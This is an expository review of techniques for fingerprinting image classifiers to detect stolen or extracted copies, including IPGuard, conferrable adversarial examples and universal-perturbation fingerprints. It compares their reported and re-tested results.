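In *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (2017), Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan had already used points near the boundary, but to watermark a model. They altered images of handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes each pixel's brightness by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the model's error. For a set of 100, they kept 50 altered images that fooled the model and 50 that did not, then fine-tuned the model until it labelled all of them correctly. This bends the boundary around the images. To test a suspect, the owner sends it the same images and counts its mistakes.

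Frontier stitching works only if its adversarial examples transfer to almost every network except the marked one. When ε was 0.025 or 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, some unmarked networks labelled enough of the images correctly to be mistaken for stolen copies. At 0.5 these false alarms disappeared, because the images then fooled the unmarked networks. IPGuard instead needs adversarial examples that transfer to copies of the protected network but to almost no others.

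With 100 images, the watermark lowered the accuracy of one of the three networks by 0.8% on average and hardly lowered another's. Le Merrer and colleagues counted a suspect as marked if it made fewer than 42 mistakes in 100. An innocent network would make so few mistakes less than 5% of the time if its answers were independent coin flips. They are not independent, for the reasons given earlier, so the false alarm rate could be much higher. The method also assumes that the thief started from an exact copy of the model. Le Merrer and colleagues left surrogates to later work.

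### How IPGuard finds a point

To make one fingerprint input, the owner picks a starting image that the source assigns to some class i, and a different class j as the target. The owner then changes the pixels of the image x to reduce this quantity:

ReLU(z_i(x) − z_j(x) + k) + ReLU(the largest z_t(x) among the other classes − z_i(x))

ReLU(s) equals s when s is positive and zero otherwise, and k is a number the owner chooses beforehand. The training algorithm Adam does the search by adjusting the image's pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. It stops when the quantity reaches zero or after 1,000 steps, though most points in the experiments took only a few steps. The owner stores the finished image with the source's label, now j, and repeats the search from other images.

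The table shows three moments in a made-up search with k = 1. The search starts from the cat picture described at the beginning, with truck as the target.

| Stage | Cat (i) | Dog | Truck (j) | First term | Second term | Source's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.1 | 3.9 | −2.0 | 7.1 | 0 | cat |
| Midway | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.5 | truck |
| End | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | truck |

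The first term stays positive until truck leads cat by at least k. Midway through the search it has reached zero, but dog now scores higher than cat, and truck leads dog by only 0.7. The second term is positive whenever a third class outscores cat, so reducing it to zero puts cat back in second place. When both terms are zero, truck comes first and cat second, and the gap between them, called the image's logit margin, is at least k. The search stops at the first image for which both terms are zero, so the margin should not be much larger than k.

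A larger k raises persistence because the scores have to change more before the label does. If fine-tuning shifts every logit at the finished image by less than k/2, truck loses less than k/2 and cat gains less than k/2, so truck stays ahead. But a larger k also lowers uniqueness, because it pushes the image deeper into the source's truck region, where independent networks are more likely to output "truck" too, as with the point (8, 6) in the toy example.

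Because k sets a logit margin rather than a distance in input space, a value that suits one network may not suit another. Cao and colleagues found good values by trial. Yang and colleagues later derived a range of suitable distances for each point.

The choice of starting image and target class also matters. Cao and colleagues started from either training photographs or random pixels, and targeted either a random class or the class the source gave the lowest probability. They found that training photographs with the least likely class worked best, and speculate that the boundary is more distinctive there. This fits the finding by Lukas and colleagues that independent networks tend to confuse the same classes. Few networks will misclassify an altered image as the class the source rated least likely.

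### Copies and independent networks

Cao and colleagues fingerprinted three source models with 100 points each: a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet for CIFAR-100 and a public ResNet50 for ImageNet. Larger fingerprints, including one of 10,000 points, brought negligible improvement.

The IPGuard paper tests copies modified in six ways. Two fine-tune either the last layer or all layers. Two reset the last layer to random weights, then retrain either that layer or the whole network. The other two prune individual weights or whole filters, then retrain the network. The paper increases the pruning until accuracy has fallen by over three percentage points, and keeps the copies made before that. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with each matching rate as a share of the 100 points.

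| Suspect model | Number | Test accuracy | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned or retrained copies | 4 | 92% | 1.00 |
| Copies with 10–40% of weights pruned | 4 | 90–91% | 1.00 |
| Copies with 1/16 to 3/16 of filters pruned | 3 | 91% | 1.00 |
| Copy with 4/16 of filters pruned | 1 | 90% | 0.99 |
| Copy with 5/16 of filters pruned | 1 | 89% | 0.94 |
| Copy with 6/16 of filters pruned | 1 | 89% | 0.85 |
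| Copy with 7/16 of filters pruned | 1 | 88% | 0.71 |
| Independent ResNet20 | 50 | 91–92% | 0.00–0.09 |
| Independent LeNet-5 | 10 | 64–67% | 0.00–0.03 |
| Independent VGG16 | 10 | 93–94% | 0.00–0.01 |
| Random forests | 10 | 40–41% | 0.00 |

Any threshold between 0.09 and 0.71 separates the two groups perfectly. The 50 independent ResNet20 networks are the most convincing part of the result. They share the source's architecture and training data and are about as accurate, yet none matched it on more than nine points. That is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, probably because most of the networks still gave the correct class for the original photograph, whereas a match required the class the source had rated least likely.

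The gap was even wider on the other two collections. On CIFAR-100, every copy matched on at least 99% of points and no independent model matched on more than 2%. On ImageNet, the lowest rate among copies was 90% and the highest among independent models was 1%. But all ten independent models in the ImageNet test had different architectures from the source, because Cao and colleagues did not have the computing power to train more ResNet50 networks. The test therefore left out the independent models that an owner is most likely to confuse with a copy, those with the source's own architecture, which had the highest rates among independent models on CIFAR-10.

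### Why ordinary adversarial examples did worse

An owner could also make fingerprint inputs with an existing method for adversarial examples. Cao and colleagues compared IPGuard with FGSM and two other such methods. The iterative gradient sign method (IGSM) repeats FGSM in very small steps and stops as soon as the source gives the target label. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the target label. The CIFAR-10 results below use the settings that worked best for each method.

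| Method | Lowest rate among copies | Highest rate among independent models | Time for 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.74 | 0.78 | 4.9 seconds |
| IGSM | 0.09 | 0.03 | 11.2 seconds |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.70 | 0.07 | 5.6 hours |
| IPGuard | 0.71 | 0.09 | 37.8 seconds |

FGSM goes too far past the boundary. One independent VGG16 matched the source on 78% of FGSM's points, a higher share than two of the copies matched. IGSM stops so close to the boundary that pruning alone changed the labels of most of its points. IPGuard and the Carlini–Wagner attack both let the owner choose how far past the boundary to go, and they performed almost equally well.

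The main difference between these two is speed. IPGuard was about 530 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 120 times as fast on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it was only 16 times as fast, taking about two hours while the attack took 34. The attack is slow because it searches for the smallest possible change to the image, which IPGuard does not do. On CIFAR-100, IPGuard's changes were about twice as large on average. Since the purpose is to identify a model, not to deceive a person, the gain in speed seems to justify the larger changes.

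More recent fingerprints are slower to make. In *IrisFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed 59 seconds to make 200 IPGuard points for a ResNet-18 and just over an hour to make a fingerprint of the same size with their own method.

### ARUC: how wide the gap is

In the IGSM row, the AUC is perfect but the gap is small. Every copy matched on at least 9% of points and every independent model on at most 3%, so the threshold must fall within a range of only six percentage points.

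Cao and colleagues therefore proposed the area under the robustness–uniqueness curves, or ARUC. Let P(τ) be the persistence and U(τ) the uniqueness at a matching threshold τ. As τ rises from 0 to 1, persistence falls and uniqueness rises. ARUC is the area under whichever curve is lower:

ARUC = ∫₀¹ min{P(τ), U(τ)} dτ

In practice they averaged the lower value over 100 evenly spaced thresholds. A score near 1 means that almost any threshold would work, and a low score means that few or none would. On CIFAR-10, IPGuard scored 0.94, the Carlini–Wagner attack 0.95, FGSM 0.63 and IGSM 0.59. Images of random pixels scored 0.35.

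We can reconstruct most of IPGuard's score of 0.94 from its matching rates. Above a threshold of 0.09, uniqueness is 1, so the persistence curve is never above the uniqueness curve. Persistence drops by one fifteenth each time the threshold passes another copy's matching rate.

| Range of thresholds | Copies still recognised | Contribution to the area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 to 0.71 | 15 of 15 | 0.620 |
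| 0.71 to 0.85 | 14 of 15 | 0.131 |
| 0.85 to 0.94 | 13 of 15 | 0.078 |
| 0.94 to 0.99 | 12 of 15 | 0.040 |
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 11 of 15 | 0.007 |

These contributions add up to about 0.88. The other 0.06 comes from thresholds below 0.09, where the test recognises every copy but also flags some independent models. That range could contribute at most 0.09, so uniqueness there must average about 70%. Even a threshold of a few percent would therefore avoid flagging most independent models.

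ARUC depends heavily on which stolen models are tested. Suppose we added 15 surrogates to the CIFAR-10 copies, and each matched the source on only 5% of points. Persistence could not exceed one half at any threshold above 0.05, and ARUC would fall from 0.94 to about 0.5, although neither the fingerprint nor the original copies had changed. An ARUC therefore means little without a list of the suspect models tested. The measure is still used, for example in *CITED* (2026), which tests ownership of classifiers for graph-structured data.

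### Thefts the experiment left out

Cao and colleagues mention model extraction as one way to steal a classifier, but none of their 39 stolen models was a surrogate, meaning a network trained from scratch on the source's answers. All of them began with the source's weights. Even for the copies described as "retrain all layers", only the last layer was reset to random values, and the other layers continued training from the source's weights. The near-perfect matching rates of these copies are therefore not evidence that IPGuard can recognise a surrogate, and in later tests it did little better than chance on distilled models.

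The tests of fine-tuning were also narrow. Cao and colleagues used the source's own training data, which a thief may not have, and made just one copy of each fine-tuned or retrained type for each image collection, 12 in all. Even if those 12 were a random sample of thieves' copies, detecting all of them would show only, with 95% confidence, that the test misses no more than 22% of such copies. How far fine-tuning moves a boundary depends on the data, the size of the training steps and the length of training, so copies made with other settings could have quite different boundaries.

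The IPGuard paper also set k for each image collection to the value that gave the highest ARUC on the same suspects that appear in its results. An owner would have to choose k before seeing the suspect. Because k is the only number tuned, this probably inflates the results only slightly, but an owner who chooses k badly could do far worse.

Later tests of IPGuard were much less favourable. Yang and colleagues modified a CIFAR-10 classifier in several ways, making 20 copies each way, and compared the copies with 120 independent models. In the table below, adversarial training means further training on a mixture of ordinary images and adversarial examples.

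| Modification | IPGuard's AUC |
|---|---|
| Pruning | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.741 |
| Random noise in the weights, then fine-tuning | 0.679 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.671 |
| Adversarial training | 0.616 |

The pruning result agrees with the original experiment, but the fine-tuning result does not. The AUC for fine-tuned copies was 0.741, which means an innocent model outscored a fine-tuned copy about one time in four. The result also varied a good deal across Yang and colleagues' five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.113. Adversarial training hurt detection even more, which is not surprising because it trains the copy on inputs similar to the fingerprint points.

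The same four people wrote the Yang and Geng papers, and in each they were promoting a rival method. They had less reason to find the best settings for IPGuard than for their own method, so these figures may understate what IPGuard can do.

IPGuard's success also seems to depend on the source's architecture. Geng and colleagues tested it on 120 stolen models, including distilled and adversarially trained ones, and 120 independent models. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.675 when the source was a ResNet-18 and 0.821 when it was a MobileNet-V2, a smaller convolutional network designed for phones. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, its AUC was 0.471 for the ResNet-18, slightly worse than chance, and 0.634 for the MobileNet-V2.

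## Conferrable adversarial examples: inputs that only surrogates inherit

In a paper first posted in December 2019 and published in 2021, Lukas and colleagues tested IPGuard on surrogates, which Cao and colleagues had not done. They found that IPGuard could barely tell surrogates from independent models. They then designed a fingerprint specifically for surrogates, using conferrable examples like those in the toy example with three lines.

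### IPGuard's points on surrogates

Surrogates matched the source's answer on IPGuard's points 17.61% of the time, and independent models matched it 16.29% of the time. The AUC was 0.63. If the matching rates in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, this AUC puts the two averages about half a standard deviation apart. A threshold that caught half of the surrogates would then also flag about 32% of the independent models.

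Lukas and colleagues wrote their own version of IPGuard for this test, and its matching rate for independent models looks high. In the original experiment on CIFAR-10, no independent network matched on more than 9% of points. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but a larger k would raise the rate, and so would a target class other than the source's least likely one. With other settings, IPGuard might therefore have done better on surrogates.

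Later measurements of IPGuard vary widely. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, measured an AUC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 surrogates, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.559 on distilled models. Both groups found that IPGuard did worse on these models than on fine-tuned or pruned copies, though how much worse depends on the set-up.

### Why a surrogate repeats mistakes it never saw

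A thief's queries will almost never include the fingerprint inputs, so the mistakes a surrogate copies can help an owner only if a wrong label on one image also affects the surrogate's answers on nearby images.

Suppose pictures lie on a line from 0 (very like a cat) to 1 (very like a dog). Two cats are at 0.40 and 0.48, and a dog is at 0.60. The source model, which was trained on other pictures, switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.45, so it mislabels the cat at 0.48. A surrogate trains on the source's labels for these three pictures, and an independent model trains on the true labels. For simplicity, assume that each of these two models puts its boundary halfway between the last picture labeled "cat" and the first labeled "dog" in its training data.

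| Model | Label it learns for the picture at 0.48 | Boundary | Answer at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | not in its training data | 0.45 | dog |
| Surrogate | dog | 0.44 | dog |
| Independent | cat | 0.54 | cat |

Neither new network was trained on an input at 0.50, but the surrogate gives it the same label as the source and the independent model does not. The same is true of every input between 0.45 and 0.54. One copied mistake has shifted the surrogate's boundary across this whole range, and the owner can take fingerprint inputs from anywhere in it.

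A real network's decision boundary depends on its whole training set and its random starting weights. In the distillation experiments described earlier, students inherited only some of their teacher's weaknesses, so an owner has to find out which ones a surrogate will share.

### Scoring a single input

Lukas and colleagues gave each adversarial example a conferrability score. Let s be the share of surrogates that give the source's wrong answer on it, and r the share of independent models that do. The score is

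conferrability = s × (1 − r)

For example, if an altered image fools 85% of surrogates and 42% of independent models in the same way as the source, it scores 0.85 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.49. This is also the probability that the image fools a randomly chosen surrogate but not a randomly chosen independent model. An image scores 1 only if it fools every surrogate and no independent model.

The toy example with three lines has only one model of each kind, so the useful point (7.2, 6.8) scores 1, and the points too close to the boundary or too far past it score 0.

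With more models, the score rises and falls more gradually as the change to the image grows. These figures are made up:

| Change to the image | Surrogates fooled (s) | Independent models fooled (r) | Conferrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 5% | 0.29 |
| Medium | 85% | 42% | 0.49 |
| Large | 97% | 90% | 0.10 |

A large change fools nearly every surrogate, but it also fools nearly every independent model. If s and r both rise by t, the score changes by t(1 − s − r) − t², which is negative whenever s and r already add up to 1 or more, as they do in the second row. From there, a larger change raises the score only if it fools additional surrogates faster than additional independent models, and few surrogates are left to fool.

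IPGuard uses the same setting k for every input in a fingerprint, while conferrability lets an owner judge each input separately by its effect on actual surrogates and independent models.

### Searching with 36 extra models

The owner doesn't have the thief's surrogate when making the fingerprint, so Lukas and colleagues used stand-ins. They trained 18 surrogates of the source and 18 independent models, then combined all 36 in an ensemble. For any image, the ensemble averages each class's probability separately over the surrogates and over the independent models, then computes a conferrability score for each class from the two averages.

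Here is a made-up example for an altered picture of a cat:

| Class | Surrogates' average | Independent models' average | Conferrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Truck | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

"Truck" is the most promising answer here, because the surrogates favour it and the independent models don't. The search keeps adjusting the pixels to raise the highest of these scores, without changing any network's weights.

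The search minimises a loss with three parts. The first rewards a high conferrability score for some class. The second pushes the source's prediction away from the one it made for the original image. Without it, the search could find an image that the source and its surrogates still classify as a cat but independent models misclassify, which would not be an adversarial example for the source. The third keeps the surrogates' predictions close to the source's. Otherwise the surrogates might all predict "truck" while the source predicts "bird", and the matching test counts only predictions that agree with the source's.

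Lukas and colleagues then discarded every example that scored below 0.95. Since s can't exceed 1 and r can't be negative, the remaining examples all have an s of at least 95% and an r of at most 5%. These examples make up the fingerprint, which the owner uses in the usual matching test.

Liu and colleagues point out that if an owner leaves out the part of the search that uses independent models, the resulting examples will also match innocent models, which a dishonest owner could exploit.

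Training the extra models also takes the most computing time. In tests by Guan and colleagues, making a conferrable fingerprint for CIFAR-10 took about seven hours, compared with under eight minutes for IPGuard. That is practical for small photographs, but if a source model took a month to train, training 36 more of the same size could take up to three years on the same equipment. Later methods still use the idea. Geng and colleagues, for instance, also compare a set of stolen models with a set of independent ones to decide which fingerprints to keep.

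### Results on new models

Testing the fingerprint on the 36 models would not show whether it works, because the search chose inputs that separate those models. Lukas and colleagues therefore tested it on ten surrogates and ten independent models that were not used to make it. Every surrogate had a higher matching rate than every independent model, which gives an AUC of 1.0. They say it is the first fingerprint to reach that score on surrogates.

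This is very unlikely to be luck. If the fingerprint could not tell surrogates from other models, and all 20 models had different matching rates, the chance of the ten surrogates taking the top ten places would be 1 in 184,756.

The fingerprint also recognised fine-tuned and pruned copies, surrogates whose architecture differed from the source's, and surrogates produced by three extraction attacks from earlier research. The result for other architectures matters because the owner can't know which one a thief will choose. Lukas and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet32, which consists of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 images are the same size, so neither dataset tests the method on the larger images that most commercial classifiers handle.

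The independent models gave the source's answer on more than half of the fingerprint inputs, so the gap between them and the surrogates was much narrower than an AUC of 1.0 may suggest. That rate is at least ten times what the 0.95 filter allowed for the independent models used in the search. The examples were nearly exclusive to surrogates among the original 18 networks, but much less so among other networks.

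Lukas and colleagues offer two explanations that came up earlier: networks tend to confuse the same pairs of classes, and models that share training data are more likely to share weaknesses. The search's choice of target class may add to the first problem. An independent model matches only if it misclassifies the input and picks the same wrong class as the source. Suppose 70% of independent models no longer classify an altered cat as a cat. If the source classifies it as a dog and 80% of those models do too, the matching rate is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. If the source classifies it as a truck and only 5% of them do, the rate is 3.5%. IPGuard's best version avoided the obvious class by always targeting the least likely one, but the conferrable search can use any class that works on its 36 models.

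A fingerprint can still work when innocent models match it at a high rate, as long as surrogates match it at a higher one, but the threshold must then fall within a narrower range. A threshold of 40% would have worked perfectly for IPGuard on modified copies of the CIFAR-10 model. With conferrable examples, the same threshold would lead the owner to accuse a typical independent model. Each fingerprint therefore needs its own threshold, and a matching rate is hard to interpret without knowing how innocent models score on the same inputs.

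Ten independent models are also too few to establish a low rate of false accusations. By the formula given earlier, even ten correct acquittals leave a 95% upper limit of about 26% on that rate. The owner selected the fingerprint inputs because the 18 independent models from the search did not match on them, so those models cannot be added to bring the total to 28 and the limit down to about 10%. For the same reason, the 18 surrogates from the search cannot lower the limit on missed thefts, which is also 26% after ten detections.

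### A harder test by other researchers

Guan and colleagues tested conferrable examples again in 2022 and got weaker results. They split each training set in half between the owner and the thief, so the thief's images were similar to the owner's but not the same ones. For each type of extraction, they trained five surrogates in each of four architectures. They also trained independent models in the same four architectures.

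The table gives the AUCs for IPGuard and for conferrable examples. Tiny-ImageNet is another collection of shrunken photographs, from which they used 100 classes.

| Stolen model | IPGuard, CIFAR-10 | Conferrable, CIFAR-10 | IPGuard, Tiny-ImageNet | Conferrable, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with all layers fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned copy | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
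| Surrogate trained on labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Surrogate trained on probabilities | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Surrogate with adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

On CIFAR-10, conferrable examples beat IPGuard's AUC by only 0.02 when the thief had labels and by 0.09 when the thief had probabilities, compared with 0.37 in the original paper. An AUC of 0.83 means that an innocent model outscores a surrogate in about one pair in six, whereas Lukas and colleagues reported perfect separation.

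Both fingerprints did much better on Tiny-ImageNet. With 100 classes instead of ten, two networks are less likely to choose the same wrong answer by accident. The source also tends to make more mistakes on a harder task, so surrogates have more mistakes to inherit. If this helps explain the improvement, the owners of the most accurate classifiers may have the most trouble recognising surrogates.

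Guan and colleagues noticed that matching rates varied a great deal between architectures. Some networks are harder to fool than others. A surrogate that is hard to fool may give the source's wrong answer less often than an innocent network that is easy to fool, even though the surrogate's boundary came partly from the source. A single threshold for all suspects can therefore miss the surrogate or flag the innocent network.

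Like the later critics of IPGuard, they were promoting a rival fingerprint. But their test was also harder in a realistic way, since few thieves have the owner's training images. All four of their architectures were convolutional networks, so they didn't test a transformer source with a convolutional surrogate, the combination for which Ojha and colleagues found almost no inherited weaknesses.

More recent evidence is indirect, because Yang and colleagues did not include conferrable examples in their 2026 comparison. Their own method also uses stand-ins for stolen and independent models, including some distilled from the source, but its AUC on new distilled models was 0.756. Training stand-ins evidently doesn't guarantee that an owner will recognise a new surrogate.

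### When the fingerprint fails

In the original paper, the method failed most clearly on a surrogate adversarially trained from scratch, which matched on only about 15% of the fingerprint inputs. Adversarial training tends to move the boundary away from ordinary images, so a change large enough to fool the source may not reach the surrogate's boundary.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. Independent models matched on more than half of the inputs, and this surrogate matched on fewer than they did, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag almost every independent model. The owner also could not treat an unusually low matching rate as suspicious, because an honest competitor who used adversarial training for security would probably have one too.

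Guan and colleagues found the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the AUC for conferrable examples to 0.52, about the same as guessing. It also lowered the surrogates' average accuracy by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the architecture, though some thieves would accept that loss. Lukas and colleagues had given their thief the true labels for a similar attack. Guan's thief had only the source's answers, so a shortage of correctly labelled data doesn't protect the owner.

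True labels weaken the fingerprint even without adversarial training. Lukas and colleagues found that surrogates became harder to recognise as the thief gained access to more true labels. The thief then copies fewer of the source's mistakes, which leaves less to make the surrogate's boundary follow the source's. At the error rate of their CIFAR-10 source, a thief who took every label from it would copy about 107 wrong labels per 1,000 new images. With true labels for half of the images, the thief would copy about 54, and with true labels for nine tenths, about 11.

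If the thief has true labels for every image and doesn't use the source model's outputs, the resulting model is independent, and the owner should not be able to detect it. The difficult cases are those in between, where a company has used another's model to label part of its data, but a boundary fingerprint may provide little evidence of this. A thief who already has most of the labels also has less to gain from extraction, since labels are expensive.

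Transfer learning adapts a trained network to a new set of images by training it further. The fingerprint survived this when the thief had no access to the owner's dataset, but failed when the thief could use the owner's kind of data. A likely reason is that correctly labelled images of the original task overwrite more of the inherited mistakes than unrelated images do.

The matching test can't be run if the adapted network has a different list of classes. Guan and colleagues adapted a CIFAR-10 model to ten classes from CIFAR-100. A network with no truck class can't match a fingerprint input whose stored answer is "truck", so neither IPGuard nor conferrable examples could produce a score. When they instead adapted the model to distorted pictures of the original ten classes, both methods had an AUC of 1.00.

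### Can a thief recognise the test?

A thief who runs the stolen model as a service could also try to detect the owner's queries and refuse to answer them. Fingerprint inputs are altered images, so they may look different from what customers normally send. Lukas and colleagues tested a detector on this task and measured an AUC of 0.67, which means it would rate a random fingerprint query as more suspicious than a random ordinary query about two times in three.

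A detector this inaccurate is of little use against single queries. If its ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a thief who blocked half of the fingerprint queries would also block about 27% of ordinary ones, which few customers would tolerate. But a hundred fingerprint queries from one account might be easier to notice than one, and the figure of 0.67 comes from one detector and may not hold for others that a thief might build.

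## Universal perturbations and adversarial trajectories

IPGuard's points and conferrable examples give local evidence, because each one tests the boundary near a single input. A surrogate can follow the general shape of the source's boundary and still fail many of these tests. Global evidence would be a pattern that holds over much of the boundary, such as the directions it tends to face, and small shifts in the boundary should disturb that pattern less.

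Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how unreliable local evidence can be. They blended pairs of images from different classes until the source model's two highest probabilities were within a millionth of each other, which puts the blend practically on the source's decision boundary. Surrogates of that source usually gave one class a much higher probability, so their boundaries did not pass through the same points, though they may still have passed nearby in input space.

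### One change that fools a model almost everywhere

An ordinary adversarial example needs a change computed for one particular image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change, v, that alters the model's label when added to most images. For a chosen failure rate δ and maximum size ξ, it has to satisfy

P(label of x + v ≠ label of x) ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

The perturbations in Peng and colleagues' experiments changed the label more than 80% of the time.

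It is surprising that a single short perturbation v can move most images across a classifier's decision boundary. Suppose the boundary near an image is roughly flat and lies at distance d, and let n be the unit vector pointing straight towards it. Adding v moves the image across if v·n, the component of v along n, is greater than d. A small colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and a random v has only about 1/55 of its length along any given direction, so it would have to be about 55 times as long as d. A short v can work on most images only if their directions n are substantially similar, so a universal perturbation is evidence about many parts of the boundary at once.

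A model has many universal perturbations. Earlier research, on which Peng and colleagues build, found that these perturbations lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so a few basic directions are enough to build them. Most of the directions n lie in the same subspace.

### Do surrogates share these directions?

Peng and colleagues claim that a surrogate's perturbations use the same basic directions as its source's, and that an independent model's do not. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. They computed many universal perturbations for the source and used singular-value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of their length. For each direction, they then added up the squared lengths of a model's perturbations along it. The inconsistency between suspect and source is

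Σ over directions (suspect's total − source's total)²

Suppose, in a made-up example with two directions, that the source's totals are 9 and 1, a surrogate's are 8 and 2, and an independent model's are 5 and 5. The surrogate's inconsistency is 1 + 1 = 2, and the independent model's is 16 + 16 = 32.

In the experiment, the surrogates' inconsistency was about a third of the independent models'. This is the paper's most direct evidence that surrogates inherit something global, because it involves no trained detector. The gap is fairly modest, though, because the measure squares the differences. Before squaring, the independent models' totals typically differed from the source's by 1.7 times as much as the surrogates' did. The perturbations were also only approximately low-dimensional. Peng and colleagues generated as many per model as an image has pixels, and these spanned every possible direction,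 though a few directions accounted for much more of their length than the rest.

### From a perturbation to a similarity score

Computing a suspect model's universal perturbations requires its weights, which the source model's owner doesn't have. The owner instead adds the source's universal perturbation to a set of images and observes how the suspect's outputs change. If the suspect is vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions as the source, its confidence should drop sharply on most of the images.

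To choose the images, Peng and colleagues grouped the source's training data into 100 clusters by their representations in the source's last layer, then took one image from each. A fingerprint consists of the suspect's class probabilities for all 100 images, with and without the perturbation. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that is 2,000 numbers.

A second neural network, the encoder, turns these numbers into a short vector. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The owner trains the encoder on the source, five surrogates and five independent models, with 200 variants of each model's fingerprint made by swapping in similar images. The training method is contrastive learning. It puts the source and its surrogates in one group and the independent models in another, then adjusts the encoder to bring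 fingerprints from the same group together and push the two groups apart. For a fingerprint i and a partner μ from its own group, the loss is

−log( e^(s_iμ/T) / Σ_ν e^(s_iν/T) )

where s is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all other fingerprints ν in the batch, and T is a constant. With T = 0.1, a partner at 0.8 and one outsider at 0.6 give a loss of 0.13. If the outsider's similarity falls to 0.2, the loss drops to 0.002. The encoder therefore learns to give scores close to the extremes, and a similarity of 0.99 does not mean that two models share 99% of their boundary.

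Peng and colleagues made their surrogates with CloudLeak, an existing attack that queries the source with both adversarial examples and natural images. The source was a ResNet18, and the suspects had four other architectures. The table gives average similarities to the source.

| Suspect's architecture | CIFAR-10 surrogates | CIFAR-10 independent | Tiny-ImageNet surrogates | Tiny-ImageNet independent |
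|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

On Fashion-MNIST, with simpler networks, surrogates averaged between 0.88 and 1.00 and independent models between 0.00 and 0.11. The AUC was 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 respectively for IPGuard. The smaller gap between surrogates and independent models on Tiny-ImageNet may be due to poorer copying, as the surrogates there classified 35% to 44% of test images correctly and the source model 48%.

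### What the 99.99% confidence measures

Peng and colleagues report that 20 fingerprints are enough to detect a theft with more than 99.99% confidence. This figure comes from a t-test of whether the suspect's average similarity to the source over 20 fingerprints differs from that of independent models by more than chance would explain. The p-values for surrogates were one in a billion or smaller.

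The 20 fingerprints are 20 sets of images given to the same networks. Like extra queries in a matching test, they show how this suspect compares with the chosen independent models, but not how often an innocent model would also be more similar to the source than those models are.

The paper's own figures show how this could go wrong. On CIFAR-10, independent GoogLeNets had an average similarity of 0.298, with a standard deviation of 0.168, and independent ResNet34s had 0.048, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Suppose an innocent GoogLeNet and a reference ResNet34 each produced 20 fingerprints with these averages and spreads. Then

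t = (0.298 − 0.048) / √((0.168² + 0.016²) / 20) ≈ 6.6

and the p-value is about one in a million. The test would declare the GoogLeNet stolen with more than 99.99% confidence, although its similarity is nowhere near a surrogate's 0.99. This did not happen in the published tests, where the average p-value for independent models was never below 0.16. But an owner who doesn't know the suspect's architecture could easily choose the wrong models for comparison.

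The limit an owner can put on the false accusation rate again depends on how many independent models they tried. Peng and colleagues trained 40 for CIFAR-10 and used five of them for the encoder. If the test cleared all the other 35, the 95% upper limit on the false accusation rate would be about 8%.

### Inherited geometry or a trained detector?

The encoder learns from examples of stolen and independent models, so it could succeed by recognising any difference between them, even one unrelated to the source model. For example, the stolen models were trained on adversarial examples and the independent models were not, which could change how a network responds to perturbations in general.

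Plots of the fingerprints before encoding give some reason to take this seriously. The surrogates form a cluster of their own, separate from the independent models but also from the source. When Peng and colleagues tried an encoder without contrastive training, the surrogates still did not overlap with the source. They evidently had something in common that the source lacked, and it was the contrastive training that brought them together with it. (Such plots squeeze thousands of numbers into two dimensions, so the distances in them are only a rough guide.)

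Several other results support inheritance. The encoder worked on architectures it had not been trained on. When Peng and colleagues replaced the universal perturbation with separate adversarial changes of about the same size for each image, keeping the images and training method the same, the scores separated surrogates from independent models less well. An encoder trained for one source also worked on a second, independent source with its own perturbation, where surrogates scored 0.85 on average and independent models 0.33. Sharing up to 90% of the source's training data did not make independent models noticeably more similar to it.

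None of these experiments fully settles the question, because a general trace of extraction could also carry over to new architectures and a second source. A better control, which Peng and colleagues do not report, would test surrogates of a different source against the first source. If they also scored 0.99, the encoder would be detecting extraction in general. If they scored like independent models, the case for inheritance would be much stronger.

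In a later test by Yang and colleagues, universal perturbations had an AUC of only 0.679 on models distilled from a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 0.598 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 score was the best of seven methods, which is better evidence that the task is difficult than that the method works well. They define the AUC in terms of matching rates, so they may have left out the encoder. If so, their result suggests that the encoder was responsible for much of the original success.

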